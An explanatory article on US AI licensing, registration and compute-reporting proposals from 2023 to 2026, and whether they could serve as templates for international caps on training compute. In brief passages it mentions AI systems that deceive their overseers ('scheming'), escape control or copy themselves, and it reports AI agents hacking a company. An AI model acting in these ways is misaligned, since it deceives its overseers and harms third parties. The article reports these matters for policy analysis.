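# National AI licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024 as templates for international caps on training compute

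## What is a licence to train an AI model, and how does it differ from a cap?

Developers train a large AI model by running thousands of computer chips for weeks or months on huge quantities of text and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts that data well. The total arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute. In 2023 and 2024, US senators, advocacy groups and European policymakers proposed rules that would require a developer to notify a government, or get its permission, before training a very large model, often one above a set amount of compute. Treaties drafted in the same years would forbid training runs above a certain size anywhere in the world. They used many of the same tools, such as compute thresholds, inspectors and duties to disclose large collections of chips. However, a licensing system lets a government approve a very large training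 run, while a cap forbids any run above its limit.

### Counting compute

The total compute used in a training run is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. The speed of a chip or data centre is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Lawmakers can attach a duty to either measure. A threshold in FLOP applies to a particular training run, while a threshold in FLOP/s applies to a data centre, whatever its owner uses it for.

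If all eight billion people on Earth did one calculation a second without stopping, they would need about 40 million years to reach 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The H100, a data-centre chip that the US company Nvidia announced in 2022, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them do about 10^22 FLOP in a week. To reach 10^25, a developer needs about 16,000 of them for a week, or 1,600 for ten weeks. These chip counts are accurate only to within a factor of about two, because newer number formats double the chip's rated speed, while time spent waiting for data from other chips offsets much of that gain.

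*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States, puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 16,000 would cost around half a billion dollars. It also estimates that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. By the arithmetic above, those runs would have needed 6,400 and 8,000 H100s, respectively, for a week.

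Compute appeals to rule-makers largely because few firms own thousands of specialised chips, and a developer can work out how much compute a model will need before training starts. It is much harder to predict what the finished model will be able to do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, treats a very large amount of compute as a first way to identify models that might be dangerous. It adds that this is a rough guide, because better data and algorithms also improve a model.

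### One training run under four rules

Suppose a company plans to run its 16,000 H100s for ten weeks, using about 10^26 FLOP, and the rule in force covers every training run above 10^25 FLOP.

Under a **registration** rule, the company sends an authority a form stating the size of the model it will train, where it will train it, and from what date. It can start training before anyone reads the form, and nobody can refuse permission. The company breaks the law only if it fails to send the form.

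**Compute reporting** requires a company to tell the authority at intervals about its chips and its training run, and perhaps also about its security and test results. The company still chooses when to start training. The authority gains knowledge, which Anderljung and colleagues call "regulatory visibility". They argue that without it, a regulator may aim at the wrong targets or write rules that backfire. Reporting also creates a security risk, since a government file on the most advanced models is worth stealing. They would keep the file small and let few officials see it.

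Reports can lead to penalties if the law also sets safety standards. An authority that discovers a breach can publicly name the company, fine it or bar it from the market. These penalties come after the breach, which is how Anderljung and colleagues distinguish ordinary enforcement from licensing.

Under a **licence**, a company must apply to a government authority and may not begin a training run until the authority agrees. The authority can refuse or approve the run with conditions, and under a typical scheme it can also withdraw permission later. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that conditions could include protecting the model against theft, keeping a register of safety incidents, and assessing risks before each new training run.

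A government could instead require the licence only when the company wants to release the model widely. Drug regulation works this way, where a firm may not sell a medicine until it has gone through testing. Anderljung and colleagues think a release licence may not be enough for models that could cause harm on a large scale. Thieves can take a model before its release, and developers often use a model internally, or have paid testers work with it, long before the public sees it. Some models may never be released widely. The paper cites LLaMA as an example of how fast a model can leak. Meta offered it in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access, and within a week people had posted it on several websites.

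The paper also discusses a licence for development, which in practice means a licence to train. It describes this kind as less common and gives two precedents from the United States. Builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and most people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins must register, pass security checks and accept inspections. A government could license each training run separately or license the company, as it does with banks.

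Under a **cap** of 10^25 FLOP, the company cannot apply for permission to exceed the limit. The limit is the same for every company, however good or bad its security and test results are. The company can either cut the run to a tenth of its planned size or wait for someone to raise the limit.

### What evidence can change

A licence is permission that an authority grants to a company after judging its evidence, whereas a cap is a fixed limit on training compute that applies to every company. Licensing therefore requires officials who can judge that evidence. Anderljung and colleagues worry that a regulator without enough expertise would depend on companies for information and might end up serving their interests. Officials who enforce a cap have a simpler job because they only need to measure training compute. Whoever set the limit has already made the safety judgement for everyone.

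Whether that favours caps depends on how good the examiners could be. Scher and colleagues list licensing, for which they cite Anderljung's paper, among the approaches they consider inadequate. They argue that nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to align advanced AI with human values (make it reliably pursue what people want). If they are right, a licensing officer could not reliably tell whether such a system was aligned.

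That argument is strongest for systems far more capable than today's. For a less capable model, an examiner can check, for example, whether the developer has protected it against theft or whether it gives useful help with biological weapons. A cap blocks careful and useful runs along with reckless ones. Scher and colleagues accept the loss of beneficial AI under their agreement because they think nobody can predict the scale at which a dangerous system will appear, so the limit has to be well below it. Anderljung and colleagues start from similar uncertainty but would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other tools look inadequate. In 2023 they thought that requiring licences for the models of the day could be excessive.

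The two rules can overlap. If no applicant can pass a licensing authority's test, the authority has in effect imposed a cap. Officials who raise a cap each time safety research improves are doing something close to licensing everyone at once. A drafter can also combine the rules. Scher and colleagues, for example, would allow small training runs without approval, require approval for medium-sized ones and prohibit the largest.

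### Companies and states

A national licensing law binds companies directly, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, and each must then pass and enforce a law that binds its own companies. The other members will want to know whether each state has done so.

A cap fits this arrangement fairly well, at least on paper. One government can promise that nobody on its territory will train above 10^25 FLOP, and another can check this by counting chips and inspecting data centres. A promise to license carefully is harder to check. Two governments with licensing offices may hold applicants to very different standards, and a government that wants its national champion to win has a reason to be lenient. Scher and colleagues assume little trust between the United States and China, so their draft relies on each country being able to check the other for itself.

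National law has the opposite weakness of applying only within a country's borders. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

### Spring 2023

Licences and caps entered politics within about two months of each other, and the cap came first, in a temporary and voluntary form. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. A week after the letter's date, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. The letter's central demand set the limit by how powerful a system is and gave no compute figure. It also offered laboratories no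 exemption for good safeguards, so the pause would have worked as a cap while it lasted.

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed licensing AI models in testimony before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, published a rush transcript that day, which may contain small errors in wording. In his opening statement, Altman suggested that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models "above a threshold of capabilities". He was more direct when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do if they were king or queen for a day. Altman's first choice was a new agency that would license every project "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. He also wanted independent audits and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether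 a model can copy itself.

When Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman to define what the law would cover, Altman said the easiest way would be to set a compute threshold, which would have to move up or down as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone create new biological agents, though he thought this would be harder to write. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he had in mind licensing for future systems, not current ones.

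Not all the other witnesses agreed. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, wanted something like the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator. Developers would have to make a case that the benefits outweigh the harms before getting a licence. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI. She saw no need for a new agency and said only that some tools might need a licence.

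The international version came up at the same hearing. Senator Dick Durbin pointed out that even a great US agency would have no authority over what came from abroad. Altman replied that the United States should lead and act first, "but to be effective we do need something global". He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, as a precedent, and he thought American power over the chip supply chain made the idea workable. Reporting that day blurred the national and international versions, and PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reports that he proposed "a U.S. or global agency".

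Six days later Altman and two of his cofounders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, put the global half in writing. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) said the world would "eventually" need something like an IAEA for AI systems far more capable than people. This body would cover any effort above a "capability (or resources like compute) threshold", and could inspect systems, test them against safety standards, require audits and restrict deployment. The word "licenses" appears only in the passage saying that models below the threshold should be exempt from such burdens.

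The post also suggests that the leading developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, which is closer to a cap. The limit would rise each year, and nobody has a ready way to measure it. The post argues against an outright halt because it would take something like a global surveillance regime and might fail even then.

OpenAI thus proposed the national and the international version within a week of each other. It imagined that companies would first voluntarily adopt parts of what the international agency might one day require, and that individual countries would then put those parts into practice. The early national rules would therefore follow the international design, which bears on whether national licensing can be a template for it.

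Altman did not keep campaigning for licensing. In May 2025 he returned to the Senate and urged lawmakers to keep doing what had worked for American technology, testimony that Fortune (2025) called "worlds away" from his first appearance. By then licensing had other advocates. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on what it calls approval regulation, names Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, who had also asked the Senate for a licensing regime. It also cites the framework of Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the 2023 hearing.

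## What licensing regimes did US senators propose?

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced a plan for a licensing agency on 8 September 2023, less than four months after the May hearing. Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by the law firm Covington, reported the announcement and Blumenthal's hope of having a detailed bill by the end of the year. A second group of senators, around the Utah Republican Mitt Romney, published its own framework in April 2024 and a bill that December.

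Senators' proposals became less restrictive over time. The 2023 plan would have required companies to get a licence to develop large models. The 2024 bill would have let the government block a model's release, and in 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal proposed only requiring developers to submit their models for testing.

### Licensing the company

The Blumenthal-Hawley framework is a sketch. AGORA's copy of the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), from an online archive of AI laws and proposals, consists of five paragraphs, one for each "pillar":

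- Licensing under an independent oversight body.
- Legal liability for harm. Victims could sue AI companies, which could not shelter behind Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.
- National security and competition with other countries.
- Transparency, including a public database of models and serious incidents.
- Protection of consumers and children.

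The licensing requirement covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models used for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. A small facial-recognition firm would therefore need a license from the same regulator as OpenAI. The text sets no compute threshold or other test of how sophisticated a model must be, although Altman had raised both options at the hearing.

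The framework also combines registration and licensing. Companies would have to register with the oversight body and, to hold a licence, maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, controlling training data and reporting incidents. The body could audit any company that applied, and state attorneys general might help with enforcement. The senators did not specify whether a company would need its licence before training a model or only before releasing one, or when the regulator could refuse or revoke a licence. The conditions concern how a company operates, so a developer that met all of them could presumably train a model of any size.

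### Approving the release

Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King had a narrower concern. In a letter of 16 April 2024, they asked the senators in charge of AI legislation to guard against models that could help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. They left privacy, bias, jobs and elections to other bills.

The framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King applies only to models trained on more than 10^26 operations, the figure President Biden had used for reporting duties in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. The company in the earlier example would be almost exactly at this threshold. The model must also be either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work. A release from Sen. Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, describes the covered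 models as "still yet to be developed".

The duties become heavier as a model approaches the public:

- **Hardware.** Anyone who sells or rents out a large amount of computing hardware for AI would report big purchases and check who the customers are, especially foreign ones.
- **Training.** Developers would notify the oversight body before starting a training run, build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from theft. This is registration with some safety duties attached.
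- **Release.** Developers would need a licence, and the examiners could consider only the four risks.

The licence would come in tiers, depending on what the evaluation finds. A low-risk model could be released as open source, for anyone to download and run, while a riskier one might be available only to vetted customers. All of these models would already have crossed the same compute threshold.

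The four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, turned this into a bill on 19 December 2024. In AGORA's copy, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds radiological threats to the list. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department and cover only models that users in the United States can access.

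The bill also sets a threshold for data centres of 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s, or perhaps half as many if officials count the chip's fastest number formats. A data centre of that speed could do 10^26 operations in under twelve days. The owner would have to report only their name and its location. A slower data centre could train an equally large model without being reported, by taking longer. The 16,000 H100s in the example run at about a sixth of the threshold speed and could train a covered model in eleven weeks.

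Chip sellers and cloud companies would have to verify their foreign customers, including who ultimately owns each customer and where it will use the product. Developers would have to follow government standards for cybersecurity and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its flaws) and report their compliance. Unlike the April framework, the bill does not require developers to give notice before each training run, and the office has no power to stop a run.

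The office's power begins at release, when the developer runs a government-designed evaluation and submits the results with a written notice. The office may then open a review, which it must finish within 90 days, and may prohibit the release if the model still poses serious risks. It measures those risks against what a person could do without the model. A developer whose release is prohibited can ask for a second review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary. Anyone who knowingly releases a prohibited model faces up to ten years in prison, and other breaches carry fines of up to $1 million a day.

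This is weaker than a licence because nothing in the bill expressly tells the developer to wait for the office's answer, although the Commerce Secretary could set timelines by regulation. If the office never opens a review, the developer can release the model. The sponsors intended this. Sen. Maggie Hassan's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, promised "a presumption of approval" and compared the review to that of CFIUS, the government committee that examines foreign investments in US companies.

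"Release" also covers only access from outside the developer's custody. A company could train a model that the office would prohibit and go on using it internally. Anderljung and colleagues had already given internal use and theft as reasons a release licence might come too late. The bill's security standards deal with theft, but the bill would not let the office stop internal use.

### Rivals or treaty partners

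Both groups of senators wrote about other countries mainly as competitors. Under the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, Congress would use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that seriously violate human rights. The framework has no clause on agreements with any of these countries.

Romney's group was more open to agreements at first. In its April letter, the group wrote that the framework "should also serve as the basis for international coordination" and insisted that US industry must keep an advantage over foreign adversaries. MIRI, whose researchers later wrote the draft treaty described earlier, welcomed the passage on coordination in its comments and called such coordination essential (MIRI 2024). By December the group had dropped the passage, but it kept the aim of a US advantage in the bill's title and opening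 declarations.

Parts of the 2024 bill would help with a treaty, because a government that knows where its largest data centres are and who buys its chips can begin to count the compute that a cap would limit. But the bill's powers would not let the United States enforce a cap on training compute, because they apply only once a developer wants to release a model. A Blumenthal-Hawley regulator might do better if it could refuse a licence to any company planning too large a training run, but the framework gives it no grounds to refuse when the company's safety programmes are in order.

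At a hearing on the framework on 12 September 2023, Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, said that safe AI needs multilateral cooperation because no country or company controls a "chokepoint", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *Oversight of AI* (2023). Altman had argued in May that American power over the chip supply chain made a global agency workable. Nvidia sells the chips that export controls would restrict, so it had an interest in lawmakers doubting that controls work. Still, if Dally was right, a licence that binds only American companies would not address much of the problem.

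### Incumbents, open models and expertise

Licensing can protect companies that already have a licence. Safety tests and lawyers cost a start-up roughly what they cost Microsoft, which can spread the expense over far more customers. A large company also has more chances to win over the regulator. There was some reason in 2023 to suspect companies of seeking this protection, because some that would need licences were asking for them. Altman had proposed licensing, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the September hearing that the framework was a "strong and positive" step. Their support is weak evidence of their motives, since a company that honestly thought its products dangerous might also support licensing.

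Blumenthal and Hawley responded by proposing strict conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff, explicitly to prevent "capture" and the "revolving door" between agency and industry. These rules might keep officials honest, but they would not reduce the cost to a small firm. The compute threshold proposed by Romney's group would protect small firms better. The group wrote in both its letter and its bill that new requirements should not bar new entrants, and in 2024 few start-ups could have afforded the half-billion dollars' worth of chips in the example. This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper, because more firms will cross a fixed threshold every year. Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary would recommend changes to the definition at least every two years, but only Congress could make them.

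The April framework's tiers were a real concession to open models, since a low-risk model could get a licence for open release. The bill has no tiers, and the office can only prohibit a release or allow it. The bill also treats anyone who fine-tunes a covered model (trains it a little further for a particular purpose) as a developer. A university lab that adapted a very large open model would then have to meet security standards for safeguarding the model's weights (its internal numbers), even though the original developer had already published them. The sponsors probably did not intend this, and regulations might have fixed it.

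Both supporters and sceptics of the idea worried about expertise. The director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had told Congress that a new agency might be needed. CSET commented that the government would first have to define safety, responsibility and harm. Romney's group offered Congress a choice between a committee of existing agencies, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency. It wanted AI scientists to work alongside weapons experts in whichever body Congress chose.

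The December bill is more detailed. Eight named agencies would each lend at least one employee for a year or more, and the office could hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules. The bill authorises $50 million, about a tenth of the price of the chips in the example. The sponsors also reduced the staff needed by having developers test their own models, which Hassan's office calls a "take-home test". Officials would mark the results against a standard scheme and could ask for more material, but they would depend on companies to run the tests properly.

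Other critics thought the plans did not go far enough. At the September 2023 hearing, Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, called audits, assessments and certifications "half-measures" when lawmakers rely on them alone. He objected that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether particular AI systems should exist at all. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) urged the senators to cover loss of control as well as misuse, because a highly autonomous system could cause a catastrophe even if its users meant no harm. The December bill instead bars the office from requiring tests for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

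### Testing first, licensing later

Neither proposal became law. In June 2024 Romney told Roll Call, in *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), that the United States had still taken no regulatory action against AI's existential risks. His group introduced its bill two weeks before that Congress ended, and the bill lapsed.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. Unlike their earlier proposal, it uses a compute threshold, again 10^26 operations. The Energy Department would run a testing programme, and every developer above the threshold would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Developers that released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day.

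The bill would require developers to have their models tested, but not to pass. Officials would send the company a report on the risks they found, but the bill would not let them block a model that did badly. The senators postponed licensing, instead directing the Energy Secretary to recommend a permanent system to Congress within 360 days, including "licensing requirements" and ways to monitor computing hardware automatically. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

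This bill's tests would cover more than those in the Romney group's bill. They would check for loss of control and for "scheming", which this bill defines as an AI system deceiving its designers or operators. But the bill has no provision for working with other countries, and much of the testing would be classified, which would make it harder to show a treaty partner the results.

The bill tells the Energy Department to draw up options for Congress, "including potential nationalization", in case superintelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks) seems likely to arrive. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, overstates this in objecting that the department could nationalise any technology it judged too dangerous, which would discourage companies from advancing. *Review* (2025), from the independent blog Chemical Facility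 Security News, makes the fairer complaint that compulsory disclosure backed by fines is already regulation and would surely grow. It also points out that the bill provides no new money.

### The bills of 2026

S. 2938 did not advance for a year. Then, in the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked the company Hugging Face, and in September a former Anthropic researcher warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the November elections, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

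Hawley had meanwhile grown more suspicious of the industry's support for regulation. At a hearing on 30 September, he answered "no, no, no" to proposals to give AI companies an antitrust exemption and a role in writing regulations, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. His next bill, with the Democrat Chris Murphy, relies on lawsuits and criminal charges. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes penalties for developers who fail to take reasonable precautions against hacking by their agents, but does not mention licensing.

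The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, came from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan in mid-2026. A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess AI companies, rather than license the companies themselves, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill also includes a power that the senators' earlier texts lacked. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or internal use, as well as its release, on finding "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power could stop training in an emergency, but a government could not use it to hold every company below a fixed amount of compute.

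Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported these terms in mid-September, citing Reuters, when the negotiators had not published a text.

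Two proposals from the left go further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The pause would work much like a cap while it lasted. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act is the purest licensing scheme since 2023. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes it as a framework and not yet a bill. Every AI company would need a federal charter, renewable every ten years. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need theirs from Congress, and high-risk systems would need approval before release. The plan also addresses concerns about incumbents by barring a company from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they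 run on. It does not define "AI company", so it is not yet clear who would need a charter.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Democrats won both chambers in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts only 56 Democratic seats in the new Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) expected an "uphill battle", partly because Trump prefers companies to police themselves. The 2023 framework's pillar on foreign rivals had the best prospects. Lau and colleagues report that House leaders of both parties supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill.

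## What did registration and compute reporting require in the United States?

Congress has passed none of these licensing bills, but AI companies have had to report to the government on their largest models. In January 2024 the Commerce Department sent developers a compulsory survey about the models they were building or planning. It acted under an executive order that President Trump revoked a year later. California, New York and Illinois have since passed disclosure laws. None of these rules has required developers to ask permission before training a model. The records they produce matter for a cap on training compute because a government cannot enforce a limit on training runs it does not know about.

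### A register of large models

In July 2023, two months after Altman's Senate testimony, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed the simplest scheme in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. At the time, Gillian Hadfield was a University of Toronto professor who had advised OpenAI since 2018, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Tim O'Reilly ran a technology publishing company. They argued that officials knew only what AI companies chose to tell them, and that the companies could only guess what their rivals were building.

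Their registry would cover models above a size and capability threshold set near or slightly above GPT-4. Developers would have to describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the model and data files. The government would have to keep the descriptions confidential. They contrasted this with the draft EU AI Act, which would have put details of such models in a public database.

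Customers would help enforce registration. The law would forbid anyone to deploy an unregistered model or buy its services, so a business could ask its supplier for proof of registration. A developer that filed a deceptive description could lose its registration and the right to sell the model. This gives the registry some of the force of a release licence. However, under the proposal a model would be struck off for bad disclosure, not for being dangerous. The ban also covers only deployment and use, so a company could train an unregistered model without breaking it.

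Hadfield and colleagues called registration "an important foundational step" towards licensing, for example of models that might manage the power grid. They put registration first because nobody yet knew what these models could do, and reading the descriptions would help officials decide which rules to write. They added that existing laws already prohibited many of the most worrying uses.

They also expected registration to separate companies willing to follow the rules from those that were not, so that law enforcement could look more closely at the second group. This would work for a company that openly refused to register, but not for one that trained a model in secret, because the registry would contain no trace of it. To find that company, officials would need another source, such as records of chip sales.

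Cuéllar and O'Reilly later collaborated on a longer report, *AI Model Registries* (2024), which recommends that national governments set up central databases of frontier models. By then the United States had a reporting scheme.

### Executive Order 14110

Hadfield and colleagues thought existing law might allow a start without Congress, and President Biden took that route on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. The order gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups (Federal Register, 2023).

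Companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", or showed an intent to develop them, had to report their current and planned training, who owned and held the model weights, how they protected the training and weights from attack, and the results of red-teaming. Dual-use foundation models are large, general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons or by evading human control. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster (a set of linked machines that can work on one task) had to report its existence, location and computing power.

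Until Commerce chose other thresholds, the duties applied above these:

- 10^26 operations for most models.
- 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.
- 10^20 operations per second for a cluster in a single data centre with a fast internal network.

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one. The 16 H100s from the earlier example, which cost about $500,000, would reach it in ten weeks. Biden's officials presumably set a separate threshold because biological models tend to be much smaller than chatbots, but it could have required university laboratories to report as well as technology companies.

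Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make sure American industry can supply the national defence and lets the government demand information from companies for that purpose. Commerce said in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that military equipment and cybersecurity software would increasingly depend on these models, so the government needed to know who was building them and whether they were reliable and secure. One stated use of the reports was to judge "whether action is necessary to stimulate development". A law for securing supplies is an awkward basis for a cap, and a court that accepted compulsory reports under it might still reject a limit on training.

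### The quarterly rule

On 26 January 2024, Commerce sent its survey to companies it had identified as developing these models. On 11 September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed replacing this one-off survey with a regular reporting requirement. Each quarter, a company would email the bureau if it planned, within the next six months, to do a training run above 10^26 operations or acquire a cluster above the speed threshold. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop notifying the bureau.

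The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds and that answering would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, roughly the work of two or three full-time staff. It noted that the 10^26 threshold exceeded the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use". Hadfield's registry, with its threshold near GPT-4, would probably have covered more models.

Suppose the company in the earlier example plans a run slightly above 10^26 operations, to start in June. It would tell the bureau by 15 April and answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. It could then start training on schedule whatever its answers revealed, because the proposed rule has no approval step. The bureau might also learn of a run only after it ended. If the company decided on 16 April to train the model and started that day, its ten-week run would end on 25 June, but its next email to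 the bureau would not be due until 15 July. Companies rarely start such large runs on the day they decide to, but one with idle chips and finished code could.

The proposal also tightened some definitions. It dropped the condition that a cluster had to be in one data centre, so a company could not avoid the duty by splitting its machines between two linked buildings. However, it raised the minimum link speed to three times that in the order. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. It measured chip speeds without "sparsity", a technique of skipping zeros in a calculation that lets manufacturers advertise higher speeds.

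### Foreign customers of American clouds

Developers can also rent chips from cloud companies. To cover foreign customers who do this, Biden used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign transactions in a declared emergency. He directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report whenever a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would have to identify the customer and the training run.

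Until Commerce wrote its own test, the reporting duty would apply only to models that needed more than 10^26 operations and were trained on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. A foreign developer could therefore avoid a report by renting a cluster half as fast for twice as long.

Cloud companies often sell through resellers in other countries. Biden wanted the companies to stop dealing with any foreign reseller that did not pass on reports of such training runs, and to make resellers verify their foreign customers. The required records would include names, addresses, sources of payment, phone numbers and the IP addresses customers logged in from. Commerce could exempt resellers with good security practices.

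At the May 2023 hearing, Senator Durbin worried that an American agency would have no authority over AI from abroad. The cloud rules would have extended American oversight to some foreign developers that rented American machines, but not to foreign companies that bought their own chips.

### Could the reports have supported a cap?

If the United States had joined a treaty capping training runs at 10^25 FLOP, the reports to Commerce would have listed the largest planned runs, the location and speed of the largest data centres, and the companies that held the resulting models. Inspectors would have known which sites to watch, because a data centre at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second can do 10^25 operations in about 28 hours. The counting rules would also have been useful, because if one country counted a multiplication and an addition as one operation and another counted them as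 two, the same cap would allow twice as much training in the first.

A company could have done a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the cap, without reporting it. The example's 16,000 H100s would also have been too slow to count as a reportable cluster. Commerce could have fixed both problems by lowering its thresholds, but that would have meant more paperwork for more companies.

Other countries would have been harder to convince, because they would have had to rely on America's account of what the companies reported. The rule relied on companies' own emailed answers, although the Defense Production Act also lets the government inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The act forbids the government to disclose what companies tell it unless the president finds that withholding the information would harm the national defence, so American officials could not have routinely shown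 the reports to a treaty partner. There was good reason for this secrecy, since the bureau called the information "extremely sensitive".

Commerce also had no power to refuse a training run. If a company reported that it was about to break the cap, officials could ask more questions and insist on complete answers, but stopping the run would take another law. A licensing system would mainly add the power to refuse.

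### January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another order, published in the Federal Register (2025) at the end of that month, required officials to review every policy, regulation and other action agencies had taken under Biden's order. The revocation removed the instructions behind the quarterly reports and the cloud rules. The Defense Production Act did not change, so a later president could try to restore them, but a treaty partner would probably want a promise that does not depend on who is president.

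The 10^26 threshold outlasted the order, since both senators and state legislators used it in their own bills.

### California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. It did not require an official to approve a model before training or release. Opponents still called it a licensing bill, with some basis, because developers could not lawfully have begun training until they met safety conditions, including the ability to shut a model down completely. The bill also put duties on providers of computing power and on auditors.

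But each developer would have decided for itself whether it met the conditions, and the state would have had to enforce them afterwards. A company confident that it met them could have started training the day it finished its safety plan.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, describes strong industry opposition and names the shutdown duty as one of the most controversial provisions. None of the later bills that CSIS examined in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan included that duty. But the idea has not disappeared. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview with American lawyers, mentions an "AI Kill Switch Act" among more than 1,800 AI bills that had come before 46 state legislatures by July 2026.

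Newsom signed a lighter bill by Wiener, SB 53, in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December. Illinois had approved a similar bill, SB 315, by mid-2026. All three require developers of the most powerful models to write a safety plan, assess and reduce the risk of catastrophe, and publish the plan, often with sensitive parts removed. The New York act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

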